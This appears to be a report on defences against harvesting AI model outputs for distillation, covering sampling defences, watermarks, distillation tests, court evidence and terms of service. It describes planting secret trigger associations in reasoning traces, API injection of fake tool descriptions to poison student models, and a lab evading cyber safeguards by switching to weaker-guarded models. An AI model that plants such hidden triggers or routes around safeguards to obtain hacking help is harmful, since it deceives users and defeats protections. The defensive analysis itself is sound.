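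### Giving many accounts the same answer

Diao and colleagues try to avoid making answers worse at all. Their method, lossless anti-distillation sampling, relies on the random numbers a model uses to choose among likely words. Because of this randomness, asking the same question twice usually produces two different solutions, and that variety helps a student model learn.

The provider sorts questions by topic, then sets the random numbers according to the topic and how many questions the account has already asked about it. Each account still gets fresh random numbers for every question, so its answers are as good and as varied as before. But if fifty accounts each ask their first question about the price of pens, they all get the same random numbers, and any that ask identical questions get identical answers.

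In the simplest version of the theory, everyone asks for the same kind of output. A harvester with K accounts that each collect T answers then has K × T answers, but only T different ones. The upper bound on the gap between the student model's performance on its training data and on new material is then proportional to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT), so with 100 accounts it is ten times as large. With real questions, the defence works best when the harvester has many more accounts than topics, and is less effective when the harvester covers a great many topics.

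Diao and colleagues tested the method with a teacher of 397 billion parameters, by far the largest in these studies. The table gives the students' scores on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval (a set of programming problems). The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Task | Student | Before training | Ordinary answers | Protected answers | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
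| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

The defence reduced the benefit of harvesting, but every student model still improved a good deal. The test also favoured the defence, because each original question appeared in ten wordings and repeated answers do the most harm when the questions are nearly the same.

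"Lossless" describes what a single account receives. An evaluator who sends similar questions from many accounts would get less varied answers, and Diao and colleagues suggest giving such users separate access. Unrelated users could also get identical answers. For example, two pupils in a class could hand in the same essay if they ask for one on the same title and neither has asked about that topic before.

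### Which defences hurt the student more than the customer?

Jiang compared nine versions of simpler defences. The teacher model had 14 billion parameters, and the student had 7 billion and trained on 10,000 answers. The table shows the strongest version of each defence. Its last column shows how often customers would have got a correct maths answer, a figure partly calculated from the losses Jiang reports.

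| Defence | Student: maths | Student: code | Student: conversation (out of 10) | Customers: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Paraphrase every answer | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | about 72% |
| Make 30% of answers wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | about 60% |
| Cut answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | about 68% |
| Remove the reasoning | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

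Wrong answers hurt customers far more than the harvester. Customers lost nearly a quarter of their correct maths answers, while the student's maths score fell by about one point. This weakens the September advisory's suggestion that providers subtly alter answers, at least if they do it by adding errors. Paraphrasing did not help either, so the damage in Ma and colleagues' experiments must come from how their rewriter changed the steps, not from rewording itself.

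Only removing the reasoning made a large difference. Jiang describes this defence as deleting the reasoning from answers the teacher had already finished, which should not affect the accuracy of the final answers. But their accuracy fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, so the deletion may often have removed or garbled the final answers too. If so, the student trained on bad answers, and the experiment overstates both the benefit of hiding reasoning and the harm to customers.

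The main results also don't include the student's score before training. Jiang chose a student that was already capable, so it may not have learned much from the teacher even without a defence. In that case, some defences may have failed only because there was little learning to prevent.

No defence lowered the student's coding score by more than a few points, which is still worrying for providers. Jiang suggests that a program contains its own reasoning, so hiding the explanation removes little. Providers also can't withhold the program from a customer who asks for one, and Alibaba's campaign targeted software engineering, among other things.

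A provider can alter images more freely, because people hardly notice some changes. RAPID, a defence by Wang and colleagues, builds such changes into the last stage of an image generator. They report that it degrades student models without adding any delay, whereas several older methods took about two minutes per image.

### How much does the harvester have to spend?

Most of these tests assume a harvester that sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, argue that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies how many requests the harvester can send (the query budget), how many different prompts it has (the data budget), and what the API lets it send and receive (the interface).

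A retest of antidistillation sampling used the original models and 5,231 GSM8K problems. It kept the data budget fixed and varied the other two. It used five strengths of the defence at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems.

With one request per problem, routine cleaning of the collected text before training recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. With two or more requests per problem, the student did almost as well as one trained on unprotected answers at the defence's three mildest strengths. Libon and colleagues then allowed one more input option, which DeepSeek's API offers and Anthropic has removed from recent models. This raised the student's accuracy by about five percentage points, and with enough requests the student recovered almost fully at all five strengths. Depending on the assumptions, a student could lose 40% of its accuracy to the same defence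 or only a few percent.

A defence that makes the teacher wrong more often also makes honest customers ask again. In one of their query budgets, Libon and colleagues gave the harvester only as many retries as an honest customer would need, and it still recovered nearly all the lost accuracy at the defence's stronger settings. A provider can't block those retries without also blocking customers who want a correct answer. But the harvester does have to recognise a wrong answer, which is easy for maths problems with known solutions and harder for a legal memo.

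Libon and colleagues didn't retest trace rewriting or lossless sampling, but they cite Allouah and colleagues, who found several defences much weaker against a student model that gives more weight to the most useful examples. Ma and colleagues found the opposite when they tried a similar idea against their own rewriting, so the outcome may depend on the defence.

All the text experiments used small students, with at most 8 billion parameters, and only Diao and colleagues used a large teacher. The results may not carry over to labs such as Alibaba or Moonshot, which train far larger models. Ma and colleagues found that rewritten steps harmed stronger students more, which would help providers, but the students in their main comparison had no more than 3 billion parameters. A large lab can also use its own model to check harvested answers and throw out the bad ones.

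Providers have nevertheless begun to use related methods. Libon and colleagues cite an analysis of leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It found that Anthropic's API could silently add descriptions of fake tools to a session, presumably so that a student model trained on the transcript would learn to call tools that don't exist.

### Do watermarks survive training?

A watermark might help a provider prove that another model was distilled from its outputs, though it doesn't prevent the distillation. A typical text watermark uses a secret key to favour some words over others that would do equally well. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured words and find more than chance would produce.

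Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports that Anthropic now watermarks Claude's text to comply with European rules on labelling AI content. Preventing distillation was not the reason. The watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. In November Anthropic extended it to some older models.

Anthropic's text watermark is poorly suited to catching harvesters, who mostly want code and exact reasoning. Android Authority explains that the mark is weaker in code and factual passages, which have fewer interchangeable words. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) adds that the mark may be undetectable in short or heavily rewritten text, and can appear on a press release that a person wrote and Claude only tidied up.

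A provider also needs some trace of the watermark to pass from the answers into the student, and research is mixed on whether it does. According to Diao and colleagues, a 2024 study by Sander and colleagues found detectable traces in a student even when only a small part of its training text was watermarked. Wang and colleagues say it is uncertain whether such traces remain after distillation. Ma and colleagues tested a standard word-choice watermark and found no trace of it in two of three students. But they asked each student at most twenty questions per test, and a faint statistical pattern may need much more text to show up.

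For their own mark, Ma and colleagues instead use the rewriter to plant a secret association, such as a made-up phrase paired with a made-up reply, in 10% of the reasoning traces. A student trained on the traces tends to give the reply when someone mentions the phrase, while other models would not be expected to. With twenty questions, the researchers detected the mark in at least 99% of tests on each of three students, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. False alarms occurred in at most 2% of tests. Three attempts to remove the mark failed, and all made the student worse at maths.

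Planting an association seems more promising as evidence than a word-choice watermark, but customers would receive the planted text too. An association in one maths solution in ten might do little harm, but one in a contract or medical summary could confuse someone. A provider would also have to keep changing the association, because a harvester that learned it could delete it.

### Testing a suspect model

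A provider can also look for signs of distillation without having marked its outputs in advance. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026), a conference poster, tests whether a suspect model predicts the teacher model's words better than it should. The teacher had 7 billion parameters, and the suspect models had 3 billion.

Chen and Du first trained 100 comparison models from the same starting model. Half, the distilled group, were trained on the teacher's reasoning on a set of questions. The other half, the independent group, were trained on reference answers to the same questions and on nothing the teacher wrote. For each of 500 questions, they measured the probability every model assigned to each word of the teacher's reasoning. They then calculated whether the suspect's result was closer to the distilled group's or the independent group's.

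A single question did little to distinguish distilled suspects from independent ones, scoring between 0.64 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Combining the scores from 500 questions separated the two groups completely. At a significance level of 0.02, the test flagged every distilled suspect (a true positive rate of 1.0) and no independent ones. It also flagged suspects trained on paraphrased reasoning, but less clearly and only at a looser level of 0.05.

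The 0.02 comes from the number of comparison models. The test counts how many of the 50 independent models score at least as high as the suspect. If none do, the result is 1/51, or just under 0.02, which is the lowest possible. A provider that wanted a threshold of 0.001 would need about 1,000 independent models. Training that many near the size of a frontier model would be extremely expensive.

Chen and Du acknowledge two further limits. The test needs questions that the suspect trained on, and it assumes that the suspect trained in the same way as the comparison models. Anthropic could take the questions from its logs if it had correctly linked the accounts to the lab, but it is unlikely to know how the lab trained its model.

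### What would this prove in court?

A result of 0.02 means that a model like the independent ones would score this high no more than about 2% of the time, not that there is a 98% chance that the lab distilled the model. If a provider tested 100 independent models at this threshold, it would expect to accuse about two wrongly.

Real models also differ from the independent ones in Chen and Du's experiment, which were given none of the teacher's text during the comparison. AI-written text is now widespread on the public web, in articles, forum posts and shared conversations. A lab that has never opened a Claude account may therefore have trained on a lot of Claude's writing, and its model might then predict Claude's words unusually well. The experiment doesn't test this possibility, which a defence lawyer would raise first. For the same reason, a model that writes in Claude's style, or even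 calls itself Claude, is weak evidence of harvesting.

Anthropic's general watermark also can't show how a lab obtained Claude's text. It appears in text that Claude writes for anyone, and much of that text will end up online. Traces of the watermark in a student model would suggest that the lab trained the model on Claude's text, but that text could have come from the web. The traces will become weaker evidence of harvesting as more watermarked text is published online.

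A provider could largely avoid this objection by testing for something that was never public. Suppose Anthropic suspects 5,000 accounts and plants a secret association only in the answers it sends them. If a lab's next model reproduces the association, it probably didn't learn it from the web, unless somebody posted those answers there. But good evidence of copying helps only a plaintiff that has a legal right to enforce, as Genius's lawsuit against Google showed.

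Anthropic might be able to do the same with its existing logs, without planting anything. It could compare answers it sent to the suspected accounts with answers to similar questions that it generated but never released. Training on web text should help a suspect model predict both sets about equally well. If the model predicted the harvested set much better, the most likely explanation would be that it had trained on those answers. Many Chinese labs publish their models' weights, so Anthropic could run this test on those models without the labs' cooperation.

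The provider would then need a judge to let the jury see the result. In US federal courts, the judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough to admit, and may consider the method's known error rate and whether other specialists accept it. Chen and Du's error rate applies to small models trained in a known way, and a judge could reasonably doubt that it applies to Qwen or Kimi. The lab's lawyers would also want to examine the secret key or association, which the provider couldn't safely use again if it leaked.

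In a civil case, though, the provider only has to show that its claims are more likely true than not, and it wouldn't rely on a model test alone. Payment records and login data might show that a lab controlled the accounts. A distillation test could then help show that the lab trained on the outputs it collected, which the provider's own logs usually can't show.

If a lab bought transcripts, the same test might show that Claude's answers were in the training data without showing that the lab had lied to anyone or broken a promise. The test also would not measure how much business the provider had lost.

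## Do terms of service deter anyone?

A reliable test for distillation would make harvesters easier to catch, but it would deter only those who expected a penalty. So far the usual penalty for breaking a provider's terms has been a closed account. Some companies obey the terms anyway, mostly those with a good reputation or a legitimate account to lose. The terms seem to have had very little effect on the Chinese labs that Anthropic accuses of harvesting its models' outputs.

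### Weighing the penalty against the gain

A company that weighs the consequences will not harvest a rival's outputs if p × S + C > G, where p is the chance of a penalty, S is the size of the penalty, C is the cost of access and G is the expected gain. Suppose a lab expects harvested answers to be worth $10 million, must pay $1 million for access, and would lose $30 million if a provider or government punished it. The lab has reason to refrain only if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 30%.

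The gain should include only the benefit that harvesting adds beyond the best permitted alternative. If the lab could get $8 million of that benefit free from an open-weight model whose licence allows distillation, harvesting would add only $2 million, and a chance of punishment just above 3% would be enough to deter it.

The table applies the test to four kinds of harvester. The entries are rough judgments, since nobody has measured most of these quantities.

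| | Likely penalty | Cost of access | Gain over permitted alternatives | Do the terms deter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large US company | Lawsuit, bad publicity, lost access | Low | Modest | Often |
| Start-up | Lost access, awkward questions from investors | Low | Large for its size | Sometimes |
| Academic group | Lost access | Very low | A publishable result | Rarely |
| Chinese lab with no lawful access | Lost fake accounts, perhaps sanctions | Higher | Large | Hardly at all |

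Terms of service are more likely to deter a large US company than a start-up. A provider can easily sue a large US company in California, and the company can afford to hire people to write training data instead of harvesting model outputs. A start-up's small harvest is much harder to notice, and a damages award means little to a firm with no money. But losing its account could ruin a start-up whose product runs on the same provider's model.

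Academics usually publish how they harvested a model's outputs, so a provider can easily find out. That doesn't deter them much, because no provider is known to have sued an academic group for harvesting.

A Chinese lab already breaks Anthropic's rules by opening an account, so the ban on training models on Claude's outputs adds almost no deterrent. The lab could lose the same accounts for using Claude through a reseller to fix one bug as for harvesting a million answers. It also has little to fear at home, where the Ministry of Commerce defends distillation as common practice.

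Sanctions could be a deterrent, especially for a company as exposed abroad as Alibaba. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese firms with financial sanctions and blacklisting. Anthropic's published counts end that month, so they can't show whether the threat worked.

### The datasets of 2023

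Early in 2023, researchers openly built datasets from the outputs of OpenAI's models. The Stanford group behind Alpaca published 52,000 examples that one of these models had generated for less than $500. Nomic AI, a start-up, collected around a million answers from GPT-3.5 in a week and released several hundred thousand of them as training data for its GPT4All model. A team led by researchers at Berkeley trained another model, Vicuna, on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online.

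The terms did not stop any of these projects, but Stanford and Nomic both restricted their releases to research and gave OpenAI's ban on competing models as one of the reasons.

That restriction affected Databricks, an American data company that had trained the first version of its Dolly model on the Alpaca examples. Customers wanted to use the model commercially. In April 2023 Databricks released a second version, trained on 15,000 examples written by more than 5,000 of its own employees, and said that OpenAI's terms were an obstacle to using the older data. This is probably the clearest public case of the terms deterring a company, although Databricks also got good publicity from offering a model that businesses could freely use.

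Large companies also care about being accused of training on a rival's outputs. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2023 news report that a prominent researcher had left Google because it had done this. Google denied training on a rival's outputs, and the researcher soon returned.

By 2026 Microsoft was using its avoidance of distillation as a selling point. According to Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else's Work*, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told a conference that the company had trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model "with absolutely zero distillation". Gizmodo connects this to the risk that a student model inherits hidden biases from its teacher. If that risk was Microsoft's reason for avoiding distillation, it would apply even without terms of service.

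Many Chinese researchers still write openly about using the outputs of American models. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviews dozens of academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) draws on patents and recruitment notices as well as papers. People who describe this use in a patent or a job advertisement evidently don't expect a provider to punish them for it.

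### ByteDance's ban

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, is the best-known example of restraint. Pekingnology's *ByteDance's Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises an account by the Chinese journalist Luo Yihang, based on anonymous insiders. In early 2023 some ByteDance engineers used GPT's answers in research on a small model. In April the company introduced checks on the use of OpenAI's API and told its model team to keep GPT's text out of the training data. It later compared samples of its own models' answers with GPT's, partly to find out whether its data labellers had secretly used GPT.

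OpenAI nevertheless suspended ByteDance's account that December, after The Verge reported on leaked documents. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bans TikTok company Bytedance from ChatGPT due to possible data theft*, the documents showed ByteDance using OpenAI's API at nearly every stage of developing a rival model, and employees discussing how to hide the evidence. ByteDance acknowledged using GPT's answers to annotate data for its model but said it had removed them around the middle of the year, according to TechNode's *OpenAI suspends ByteDance's access to ChatGPT after it reportedly violates usage terms* (2023). Most of ByteDance's use went through Microsoft's cloud, and OpenAI called its use "minimal".

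The 2023 rule seems connected to OpenAI's terms. Caixin's *ByteDance Rebuts Claims It Violated OpenAI Terms of Use* (2023) reports that ByteDance described its April safeguards as a way to avoid breaking those terms. Unlike DeepSeek in 2026, ByteDance was also using the models through an account it could lose.

The terms are a much weaker explanation for why the ban survived. According to Luo, ByteDance's Seed research team held at least three major debates about dropping it, starting in 2025. DeepSeek's R1 prompted the first. The second came when American labs began training on a new generation of Nvidia chips that Chinese companies couldn't buy. The third followed the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, when researchers proposed a compromise: Seed would distil only open-weight models. It could run these on its own servers, without fake accounts and with much less legal risk.

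ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, also rejected the compromise, telling the company's Seed team, "We can accept being temporarily behind, but do not distill." Seed may still distil its own models, and TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance's Seed team won't rely on AI distillation* (2026) notes that the reported statement was not a companywide ban on all distillation.

Accounts of Zhang's motive differ. The Information reported that one reason was ByteDance's history with the US government over TikTok, while Luo's sources say TikTok carried "almost zero" weight and that Zhang wanted Seed to develop frontier abilities itself. The second explanation flatters ByteDance more, but it better fits the ban on distilling open-weight models. The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports* relays a similar account from The Paper, a state-backed Chinese outlet,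 in which Zhang criticises using other companies' outputs to climb leaderboards.

Anthropic doesn't accuse ByteDance in either of its reports on distillation, which is consistent with ByteDance having obeyed the policy but doesn't prove it. The restraint may have held ByteDance back. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) notes that rivals' models have surpassed ByteDance's best ones, although nobody can say how much of that gap distillation would have closed. Each debate over the policy also became harder as competitors improved, so one lab's harvesting can make it harder for another to abstain.

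### Musk's testimony

Elon Musk's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* is the best evidence that a large American company has disregarded terms of service. On 30 April 2026, OpenAI's lawyers asked Musk whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026) reports that he answered "partly" and said it was "standard practice" to use other companies' models to validate one's own.

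Validating a model means checking its answers, while distillation means training it on another model's answers. Tishler expects future defendants to use this distinction, because both activities involve sending many structured questions and saving the replies. A provider would have to prove that the replies were used for training, not testing. Musk admitted to distillation, but his word "partly" leaves open how much xAI did and whether it made much difference to its models.

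Musk's admission came out only because he had sued OpenAI over something else. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) calls the trial a reminder of why technology companies rarely sue each other. The risk of having to answer questions under oath gives an American company a reason to obey the terms of service, and a lab in Hangzhou largely lacks that reason. But OpenAI had not publicly sued xAI over distillation by early December, even after the admission in open court, so a start-up founder could conclude that the expected penalty for an undetected breach is very small.

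### Before and after February

Anthropic's reports allow a rough comparison for the three labs it named in February.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000, period not stated | over 12.1 million in 14 days | about 80 times |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million, period not stated | over 23 million in three months | about 7 times |
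| MiniMax | over 13 million, period not stated | no count | unknown |

If the February disclosure had deterred these labs, at least DeepSeek's and Moonshot's counts would probably have fallen. It didn't obviously deter other labs either. Xiaomi was harvesting in March and April, within weeks of the disclosure, and Alibaba's much larger campaign ran from May to July.

However, the increases may be partly or even wholly artificial. If Moonshot's February total covered only two weeks, it averaged about 243,000 exchanges a day, almost the same as the 250,000 a day from May to July, so its harvesting hardly grew. That doesn't explain DeepSeek's increase, because its entire February total equals about four hours of its July traffic. But Anthropic strengthened its classifiers between the two reports, so it may have missed most of DeepSeek's earlier requests.

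The figures for Alibaba show how hard it is to separate these explanations. In its June letter to two senators, Anthropic alleged 28.8 million exchanges between late April and early June, according to Stan. The September report gives a figure of over 151 million for May to July. At least 122 million of those exchanges must therefore have taken place after the period covered by the letter, which would mean that Alibaba sped up, or have been missed when Anthropic wrote the letter, which would mean that Anthropic got better at counting them.

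MiniMax might be the exception. It had the highest count in February and none in September, so it may have reduced its direct harvesting. It may also have moved the harvesting to the reseller that Anthropic says MiniMax secretly owns, where it would be mixed with paying customers' traffic.

Even accurate counts would not show how much the labs would have harvested without the disclosure. Claude also improved during those months. This made its answers more valuable, which could have outweighed a small deterrent effect.

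Bans and publicity probably did not deter these labs much. This is little evidence of how they would respond to a large fine or a loss of chip supplies, because none of them had faced either over distillation.

### What changed Zhipu's behaviour

Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu wanted to improve the model's hacking abilities. Its researchers used public records of software flaws to write practice problems and tried to collect Claude Fable's solutions. Anthropic reports that Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the results until Zhipu gave up. The researchers then switched to another American company's leading model and to Claude Opus 4.6, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. They used the other company's model to solve the problems and Opus mainly to grade the solutions.

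The comparison between Fable and Opus is close to a natural experiment, since the same Anthropic terms covered both models but they differed in whether they gave useful answers. In the deterrence test, the safeguards reduced the gain from harvesting Fable, while the penalty stayed the same. But Zhipu switched targets instead of stopping. One provider's stronger safeguards can therefore send harvesters to a competitor or to the provider's own older models, so a provider that wants to protect an ability has to guard every model that has it.

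Anthropic had designed those safeguards to prevent misuse in hacking, so they wouldn't help much with ordinary coding or arithmetic. The delay to Zhipu's next flagship model suggests that defences aimed at distillation can also have an effect. The Business Times reports that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. On 23 November Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of that size. Zhipu says GLM-5.4 can match much larger models. Only one anonymous source says that safeguards contributed to the delay, but this fits the sharp fall in harvesting that Anthropic reported in October.

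### What else the terms do

Terms of service can be useful to a provider even when they don't deter anyone, most immediately by justifying a ban. Without a written rule, a provider could still refuse to serve a customer, but one who had paid might demand a refund or damages. The terms also let the provider act on whichever breach is easiest to prove. Anthropic's September report describes researchers who used Claude to study venoms and toxins, work that its biology classifier was not designed to stop. Anthropic closed their accounts for evading its regional restrictions, so it didn't have to prove that the research was dangerous. It can treat a suspected harvester the same way.

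The terms also make it harder for a harvester to plead ignorance, which helps with claims that depend on what the defendant knew, such as interference with contract. They may also help with a trade secret claim, though Tishler considers that an open question.

Providers also cite their terms when asking for government action. Anthropic complained that Alibaba had violated its terms of service and said the harvesting called for a coordinated response from government and industry, but as Gizmodo points out, it did not allege anything definitively illegal. The NSA, CISA and FBI likewise describe the labs' methods as breaches of American companies' terms of use. The bills before Congress would give such breaches legal consequences that the contracts alone don't have.

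The terms probably have the most influence inside companies with lawyers, auditors and a reputation to protect. If an engineer at a bank proposes to train an in-house assistant on Claude's answers, the bank's lawyers may read the clause about competing products, be unable to tell whether it applies, and say no. That decision won't appear in a provider's logs, whereas a breach may end up in a threat report, so the available evidence understates how well the terms work.

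### Who pays for obeying them

The terms mostly burden people who take them seriously. Stanford's examples cost about a cent each. If Databricks' employees spent ten minutes on each of their 15,000 examples, the work took 2,500 hours. At a hypothetical $50 an hour, that comes to $125,000, or more than $8 per example. A large company can afford that, but a three-person start-up or a doctoral student probably can't.

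Henderson and Lemley argue that the terms discourage good-faith research and constrain competition. Suppose two university groups each want to build a small model to explain medical leaflets in Portuguese. The first reads the terms, can't tell whether a freely released model would "compete" with the provider's, and uses a weaker teacher model whose licence is clear. The second ignores the terms and publishes a better model. The terms have done very little for the provider, since neither group threatens its business, and they have put the more careful researchers at a disadvantage.

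Companies that never broke any terms can also face legal risk. Tishler describes a start-up that builds its product on an open-weight model and later learns that the model's developer had distilled it from a frontier model without permission. The start-up might be liable if a judge decided that the outputs contained trade secrets and it had reason to know of the unauthorized distillation. Tishler advises companies to investigate where the models they use came from, which is sensible but hard to do because developers rarely publish their training data.

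Sokhansanj worries that badly targeted measures against distillation could keep legitimate open models out of the market and concentrate AI in a few companies. Terms of service are badly targeted because they restrain a cautious American competitor far more than a Chinese lab working through a reseller, even though providers defend them partly on national security grounds.

Providers could reduce this drawback without giving up much protection. They could expressly permit small-scale academic distillation, say what counts as a competing model, and sell licences to companies that want to train on more outputs. Permission to collect 50,000 answers would have covered nearly all of the Alpaca dataset, but only about one sixtieth of what Alibaba collected on its busiest day.
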